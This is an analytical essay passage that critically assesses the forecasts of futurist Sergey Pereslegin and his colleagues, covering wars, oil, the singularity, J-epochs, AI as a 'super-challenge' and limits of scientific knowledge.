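| A fork: Russia may start choosing its elite by ideas instead of clan loyalty | Clan loyalty continued | A fork allows either outcome |

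The oil forecast is the best of these. Brent averaged about $109 in 2013, and few analysts expected such a fall, so an error of a few weeks hardly matters. But Zolotarev graded his own group's work, and the slide dates from ten years later and gives no percentage.

He also lists successes from other years. Participants in the 2015 session predicted that Britain would leave the European Union, which it voted to do in 2016, but in the same line they predicted the Union's collapse, which has not happened. In 2017 the experts predicted that the acute phase of a world crisis would fall between December 2019 and March 2020. They had compared economic cycles of about 4, 10 and 19 years and found that all three would turn down together.

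The dates fit the start of the pandemic remarkably well, though business cycles do not cause viruses. In later slides, *Макрорегиональный мир и Россия* ("The Macroregional World and Russia"), Zolotarev (2025) adds that the second scenario was an epidemic. He dates this forecast "2017 and 2020", which leaves it unclear whether the group named an epidemic in 2017, which would be its most striking success, or added it in 2020, when it would no longer have been a forecast.

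The group's military forecasts are more specific. According to Zolotarev and colleagues, in 2015 and 2016 the experts expected a European war of drones and mass armies, with between several hundred thousand and a million men mobilized. They expected most losses at the front to come from artillery that fires from hidden positions and moves quickly. Russia called up about 300,000 men in September 2022, and artillery caused most of the deaths in the first phase of the war, before drones overtook it. Zolotarev and colleagues admit that they failed to conclude that the fronts would become static, although their premises suggested this.

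They have since turned this lesson into a rule. A war becomes static if any three of four conditions hold:

- the war does not match what people expected before it;
- both sides make the same decisions and the same mistakes;
- neither side can hide its movements;
- hidden, mobile artillery causes at least 70 per cent of losses.

The rule came after the event, but it could be tested on the next war.

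### The forecasts in his columns

In his *Zavtra* columns, Pereslegin forecasts under his own name. In "ЕС не готов к войне с Россией" ("The EU Is Not Ready for War with Russia"), an interview from the autumn of 2026, he expects a civil conflict in the United States. He calls it necessary for the country's next stage of development. He thinks it will probably be very bloody, but that America will come out of it much stronger. He sees Elon Musk's return to politics as a step towards the conflict and the American army's new religious department as preparation for it.

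Pereslegin gives no date or probability for the conflict. Political scientists often call a conflict a war once it kills a thousand people in battle within a year. Because he links the conflict closely to Donald Trump, a reasonable deadline would be the end of Trump's term in January 2029, though Pereslegin never agreed to it and would not be bound by it. The forecast would then succeed only if organized American forces fight each other on that scale by that date. As of early December 2026, no such conflict has begun.

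Another forecast in the same interview is much easier to check. Pereslegin argues that NATO cannot begin a serious operation against Russia before it has a railway from central Europe to the Baltic states. The builders have postponed completion from 2025 to 2030 and now to 2034, and he recalls the cost rising from about €6.5 billion to almost €24 billion. A large NATO offensive from the Baltic states before the line opens would prove him wrong. Armies do depend on railways, and construction is a better guide to their plans than ministers' statements. But few people expect such an offensive, so its absence would do little to support his argument.

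Forecasts of uncertain events can be scored if they state probabilities. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave an American civil war a 70 per cent chance would score 0.09 if the war came and 0.49 if it did not. Averaging the scores over many forecasts separates skill from luck. Scenarios with neither probabilities nor deadlines cannot be scored, and the forecaster can always say that the event is still to come.

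Pereslegin does not seem to have answered this objection directly. Zolotarev comes closest when he writes that in a systemic crisis one should move from forecasting the future to designing it. On this view, a scenario is useful if it leads to good decisions, whether or not it comes true. But a planner dividing a limited budget between dangers needs to know how likely each one is. Zolotarev also wants every official in his tree of goals to be judged by a numerical indicator, but his group has not applied that standard to its own forecasts.

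The group has made at least one forecast with a deadline. In 2023, Zolotarev and colleagues said there was a "high probability" of a war between the United States and China after 2030, mainly conventional but with some local use of nuclear weapons. Two years later Zolotarev put its start at about 2032–34, so the forecast will have failed if 2035 begins without such a war. The timing depends partly on a hypothesis from 2021 that small wars over resources break out while a wave of new technology is rising, and a world war breaks out when the wave peaks. The historical evidence only partly supports this, because on the usual dating of such waves the First World War came near a peak but the Second came near a low point.

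## What he says about the singularity and artificial intelligence

Pereslegin's forecasts of wars and oil prices look at most a few decades ahead and assume that people will still be making the decisions. The idea of a technological singularity drops this assumption. In *The coming technological Singularity*, the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He reasoned that such entities could design still better ones, faster than people could follow, and called this the point where our earlier models stop working. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) again defined the singularity by the arrival of intellect and creativity beyond those of present-day humans.

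In March 1993, Vinge expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, eight weeks after Pereslegin and his co-authors presented "The Interwoven World". No machine had surpassed people in every area by then, but Vinge's essay also gave a wider range, 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended.

"The Interwoven World" does not use the word "singularity". No known lecture or article under Pereslegin's own name discusses the subject, but he lectures often, so one may well exist.

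### J-epochs

Ageev and colleagues deny that humanity has ever developed exponentially over the long run, whether in population, technology or knowledge. They argue that exponential growth happens only within limited periods, which they call J-epochs, presumably after the shape of the curve. In their view, every J-epoch ends in globalization and then a social catastrophe. They think the present one, now more than three hundred years old, is close to its end. They expect humanity to survive and reassemble itself into more complex structures, and they predict that the catastrophe will not stand out much beside those of the Bronze Age, antiquity and the Middle Ages.

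The co-authors give no dates or growth rates for any earlier J-epoch, so the claim that J-epochs always end this way is hard to check. Population is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. The world had about 600 million people in 1700 and has about 8.3 billion now, but the yearly growth rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The peak agrees well with 1967–73, when the co-authors say the first signs of crisis appeared. But growth slowed because families had fewer children, and the population did not collapse.

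Andrey Korotayev, a social scientist at HSE, where Gromov also works, expects a slowdown too, and bases this on fitted curves. In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, he fits a hyperbola, x = C/(T − t), to each of two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilization. Here x is the pace of change, t is the date, and C and T are constants. Unlike an exponential quantity, which doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite, a hyperbolic one doubles each time half the remaining time before T passes. If T were 2100, the pace would double between 1900 and 2000, again by 2050 and again by 2075, and would be infinite in 2100. Korotayev's fits put T at about 2027 and 2029.

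Since nothing real becomes infinite, he reads the date as the point where acceleration gives way to slowing. IQ.HSE's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, which presents another study he co-wrote, puts the singularity at 2106 and calls today's apparently rapid technological growth illusory. The two sets of dates are almost eighty years apart, so the result depends heavily on what is counted. Extending such a curve is also risky. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had stopped following the curve by the 1970s.

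Korotayev's slowdown is the simpler explanation of the population figures because it needs no catastrophe. The co-authors' claim that crises keep coming faster, even though growth does not accelerate for long, also creates a problem for their account. If the gaps between crises kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many crises would fall just before a single date, as in Korotayev's curves.

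None of this shows whether Vinge was right. His singularity depends on someone building a mind better than a human one, which could happen while the world's population and economy were shrinking, if someone could still pay for it.

### Artificial intelligence as a second super-challenge

The co-authors take machine minds seriously, but for another reason. The British historian Arnold Toynbee explained each civilization as a response to a challenge, such as a harsh environment or a hostile neighbour. Ageev and colleagues extend the idea to human society as a whole, which they regard as a response to a "super-challenge". Until now death has been the only one, which is why they think fear holds the sociosystem together. They argue that AI is the second. The table lists their criteria, with an assessment of how well each case meets them.

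| Criterion | Death | AI |
|---|---|---|
| It faces every person and every community | Yes | Increasingly, as AI spreads |
| It does not recur in cycles | Yes | Probably |
| It stands outside history | Yes, it is older than humanity | Doubtful, since AI research began in the 1950s |
| Nobody can remove it, and attempts to do so bring it back in another form | Yes; medicine only postpones it | The co-authors do not argue for this |

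They start with the familiar effects of AI. It causes unemployment, strips professions of their skills, and lowers the social status of many specialists, including managers, soldiers and scientists. Life in a digital world also damages people's sense of who they are.

The co-authors then describe three deeper challenges. The first is that AI thinks more powerfully than people in some respects, at least when it handles very large amounts of data. The second is that it does not think like a human. The third is that it confronts people with a "dead" consciousness, something that is not alive but seems to have a mind. They call this third challenge irrational but socially important, and say that stories about zombies have exploited it since antiquity. So far, however, many users have become attached to chatbots, which is not how people in those stories react to the dead.

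They think the most important effect of AI is that humanity loses its monopoly on reason. They hold that the sociosystem presupposes a single reasoning species, so AI undermines the way society is organized as well as particular jobs. They also write that AI casts doubt on the meaning of our existence, as death does on existence itself.

History gives reasons to doubt that society needs the monopoly. The co-authors date modern humans to about 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals, who made tools and controlled fire, survived until about 40,000 years ago, so for most of its existence our species shared the Earth with at least one other that could reason. Most societies since then have also believed in gods, angels or spirits wiser than humans, and these beliefs often strengthened the social order. But these imagined beings did not compete with people for work, so AI could still be a new kind of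 rival.

Chess is a small test of the claim about meaning. It has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so people evidently do not need to be the best at something to find it worth doing. But few chess players earned a living from the game, and a translator or programmer who loses both income and standing is in a harder position. The familiar effects at the start of the argument are therefore better supported than the loss of meaning at its end.

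The missing criterion also matters because governments could in principle forbid advanced AI, or a collapse could destroy the factories that make its chips, whereas no law can abolish death. A defender might answer that people would keep the idea and rebuild the machines. That would make AI more like nuclear weapons, which are also hard to abolish and threaten everyone, and the co-authors do not explain why such weapons are not a super-challenge.

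Ageev and colleagues treat the second super-challenge mainly as proof that there can be more than one. They argue that if people can conceive of two independent super-challenges, people can conceive of any number, and culture may take on entirely new functions. They expect AI to be an important part of the next twenty years but think this wider change will matter more. They also suggest that the character of such a civilization might come from whatever in it is not a response to any super-challenge. They call this the hypothesis of asymptotic freedom, a term from the physics of quarks, which interact more weakly the closer together they are. Their argument from two super-challenges to many is weak, because being able to imagine a challenge does not make it happen.

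### The Meillassoux number and the sophiosphere

The co-authors rank everything, including minds, on a scale they call the Meillassoux number, or Q. The name presumably refers to the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who treats matter, life and thought as successive beginnings, each of which did not have to follow from the one before. Empty space-time has a Q of 0, dead matter 1, living matter 2 and human reason 3. Things that show some signs of the next level get fractional values. A crystal, which grows, is slightly above 1, and bees and early hominids are slightly above 2. On this scale, evolution of any kind is a rise in either the average Q of a whole or the highest Q that any part of it has reached.

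Ageev and colleagues say that Q has risen by 0.3 to 0.4 over about five thousand years of civilization, but do not explain how they got this figure. Without a rule for measuring Q, the scale only puts things in order, as a list of military ranks does, and an average of ranks has no clear meaning. In an average weighted by mass, the appearance of humans would hardly change the figure for life on Earth, because humans make up about a ten-thousandth of its mass.

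Some scales of complexity can be measured. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, for example, ranks stars, plants, animals and societies by the energy that flows through each gram of them per second. His scale gives some odd results, such as ranking a jet engine above a brain, but anyone can check them. Q can't be checked this way because nobody can calculate it.

Another fault of the scale is that it has no place for AI. The co-authors give AI no Q, even though the "dead" mind is one of the challenges they describe, and it is hard to see what Q they could give it. A computer that reasons is dead matter with the abilities of level 3, but it has skipped level 2, and a scale with a single dimension can't represent that.

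They use Q to describe the sophiosphere, the society they expect after the sociosystem. They distinguish three basic human emotions, fear, curiosity and love, partly based on the work of Stanislav Grof, a psychiatrist who believed that the experience of birth shapes the adult mind. Few psychologists accept that theory, and most lists of basic emotions are longer and include anger. In their account, fear drives the sociosystem, while people in the sophiosphere act mainly out of curiosity. They expect production to run more or less by itself, learning about the world to become the basis of life, and languages and methods of translation to develop quickly. The sophiosphere resembles the Strugatskys' Noon Universe.

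A third stage, based on love, would operate on the scale of the universe, with stars and star clusters as members of society. The co-authors say its properties cannot be known today, but also that its basic process will be creation, including creation out of nothing.

The sophiosphere requires a Q above 4.0, and they expect the change to take thousands of years. If human reason had a Q of 3.0 when civilization began and Q kept rising at the rate they give, it would reach 4.0 in roughly 7,500 to 12,000 years. That is far too late to help with a crisis of this century or with the effects of AI over the next twenty years, so for anyone alive now the sophiosphere is an ideal and has little value as a forecast.

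### Could AI end the crisis?

Pereslegin and his co-authors list artificial intelligence first among the technologies for the coming cognitive phase. But they write that attempts to use AI, digitalization and robots to overcome the difficulties of the present phase will have "very limited success" and will cause secondary crises, the most important being the spread of AI.

Their idea of a phase barrier can reconcile the two claims. The first farmers did not save the hunters from famine, although farming later fed far more people than hunting had. AI also mainly affects production and management, and the co-authors think the limits of science and a social order based on fear are separate causes of the crisis. Their disagreement with more hopeful forecasters is therefore largely about timing, and for them to be right, AI would have to mature too late to help.

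AI is maturing fast. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

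Such a curve cannot refute the theory of J-epochs, because the theory predicts exponential growth until the collapse. The curve is evidence against the idea that technological growth in general has already begun to fade, and it makes it less likely that AI will arrive late. But METR's tasks are largely about software, and a system that writes programs well may not improve harvests, energy supplies or relations between states. Testing the co-authors' pessimism would require evidence on whether AI raises output per worker or makes food and energy cheaper. They don't say how much improvement would exceed "very limited success", so they could describe almost any result short of full recovery as a confirmation.

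The co-authors do not explain how AI could survive the collapse at the barrier to define the next phase. In their account, a globalized economy depends critically on its transport links, and a crisis ends with the loss of key technologies. AI would be among the technologies most at risk, because the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, from factories that use Dutch machines with parts from several other countries.

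### AI and the Leibniz limit

In this theory, science has its own crisis. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who died in 1716, is reputed to be the last person who "knew everything". Ageev and colleagues use "Leibniz limit" for the point at which human thinking can no longer hold all scientific knowledge. They say that by the end of the twentieth century there were tens of thousands of disciplines, and that each new one also created jobs for scientists. Hundreds of thousands of people now hold pieces of knowledge that nobody can put together. The idea probably comes from Pereslegin, because it already appears in the abstract of *Cognitive Limits of Scientific Thinking*, an article on his INES author page.

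In their example from prehistory, specialists in ancient humans draw migration routes across land that, according to specialists in ancient ice, glaciers completely covered at the time. The co-authors name no region, but something similar happened in research on the first Americans. A corridor between two ice sheets seems to have opened too late for the earliest known inhabitants to have used it. Researchers in the two fields compared their results, and many archaeologists now favour a route along the Pacific coast instead. The co-authors call contradictions between disciplines "unresolvable", but this one was not, although specialization does make them harder to notice.

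They give AI a useful but modest role in the solution. It can put the whole database of knowledge into a meaningful order, which should guide further research, while universities and academies serve as libraries of living experts. But they insist that classifying knowledge is not the same as combining it. They also contradict themselves, first writing that the pieces cannot be assembled and later that the limit can in principle be overcome.

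The weak point is the assumption that a human mind has to do the assembling. When discussing the super-challenge, the co-authors grant that AI already thinks better than people about very large bodies of data, and the scientific literature is one. If so, the Leibniz limit applies to people but not necessarily to AI.

Recent work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge bears on this. With heavy use of AI, they proved that the equations for a viscous fluid can produce infinite speeds even when no outside force acts on it. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Computers can check both proofs step by step. Terence Tao discusses their work in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), where "singularity" has its mathematical meaning.

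AI has therefore already done more in science than sort what people know. Computer checking also lets mathematicians trust a long argument that no one person has followed in full, which reduces the danger of specialization. But the result belongs to one area of mathematics, so it does not show that AI can connect distant disciplines. A computer cannot check a claim about ancient glaciers in the same way, because the claim depends on samples, dates and judgement.

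The co-authors consider another barrier, the "Hodgson limit", more serious. A science reaches it when it tries to answer every question about what exists and produces paradoxes that undermine its own foundations. They say this happened to mathematics with set theory in the late nineteenth century and to physics with quantum theory in the early twentieth. Computer-checked proofs don't help, since they show only that a conclusion follows from its axioms. The co-authors infer too much when they say it is becoming unsafe to base major decisions on empirical science. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but it predicts the magnetism of the electron to about one part in a trillion, and engineers rely on it to design computer chips.

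Pereslegin has also criticized science for being too unified. According to its abstract on INES's author page, "Effect of the 'Foreign Field'" argues that a single globalized science narrows humanity's possible futures, and considers how language and national interests shape research. This is compatible with his complaint that science is fragmented if he objects to one method being used across thousands of isolated subjects. But several national sciences, each with its own methods, would make those subjects even harder to combine.

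### Language models, safety and control

The co-authors presented their paper two months after the release of ChatGPT but do not discuss language models in it. No lecture by Pereslegin on the subject from 2023 to 2026 has been found, nor has the text of the 2026 book. The book's keywords show only that he and his colleagues kept the idea of the AI super-challenge. He has taken part in professional discussions of AI. ISTINA, a Russian database of research activity, lists Sergey Pereslegin of Knowledge Reactor, the name of the futurist's research group, as a moderator of a panel on the philosophy of AI. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber was the special guest, and the entry does not record Pereslegin's views.

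"The Interwoven World" also contains no proposals for AI control, safety or regulation, and no statement by Pereslegin on these questions has been found. The theory is compatible with such proposals. Societies cannot abolish death, but they have responded to it with medicine, laws against murder and rules for inheritance, and by the same reasoning they could create institutions to deal with AI.

Ageev and colleagues write that the present mass extinction could include humans only if a more efficient ecosystem arose, with a Q of 3 or more and no place for *Homo sapiens*. They treat this as a theoretical possibility and do not mention AI here. But they give reason a Q of 3 and say that AI is ending humanity's monopoly on it. Machines that could reason, run their own factories and manage without people would come close to meeting the condition. The co-authors nevertheless conclude that the coming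 catastrophe will not destroy humanity, without returning to this exception.
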